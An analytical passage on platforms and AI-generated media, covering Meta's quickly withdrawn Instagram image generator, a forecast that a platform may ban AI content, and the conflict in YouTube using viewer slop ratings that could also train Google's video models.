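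In July 2026, Meta misjudged what its users would accept from a new image generator, which let people create pictures from the photos on any adult's public Instagram account by typing the username. Meta included those accounts by default and didn't notify their owners. It withdrew the feature within three days, after complaints from actors' unions, talent agencies, privacy advocates and users, according to IANS's *Meta discontinues AI image generation feature within three days of launch* (2026). The complaints were about consent, so they are weak evidence of whether people enjoy AI pictures.

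Hutchinson concludes that platforms have overestimated their audiences' enthusiasm for AI, and expects one of them to ban AI-generated content altogether. The small audiences for Sora and Vibes support the first claim for separate AI feeds, but the billions of views for AI animals on YouTube suggest that it doesn't hold for all AI video. Without a reliable way to detect AI, a complete ban would also leave wrongly flagged creators with no platform.

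A company can sell AI tools and restrict slop without contradicting itself, much as an email provider lets people send messages and blocks spam. Using the same data for both purposes creates a difficulty. Constantin reports concern that Google could use YouTube's survey answers to train its own video models. Ratings of what looks like slop would help YouTube demote it, but would also help Google build a generator whose videos viewers were less likely to recognise as slop.
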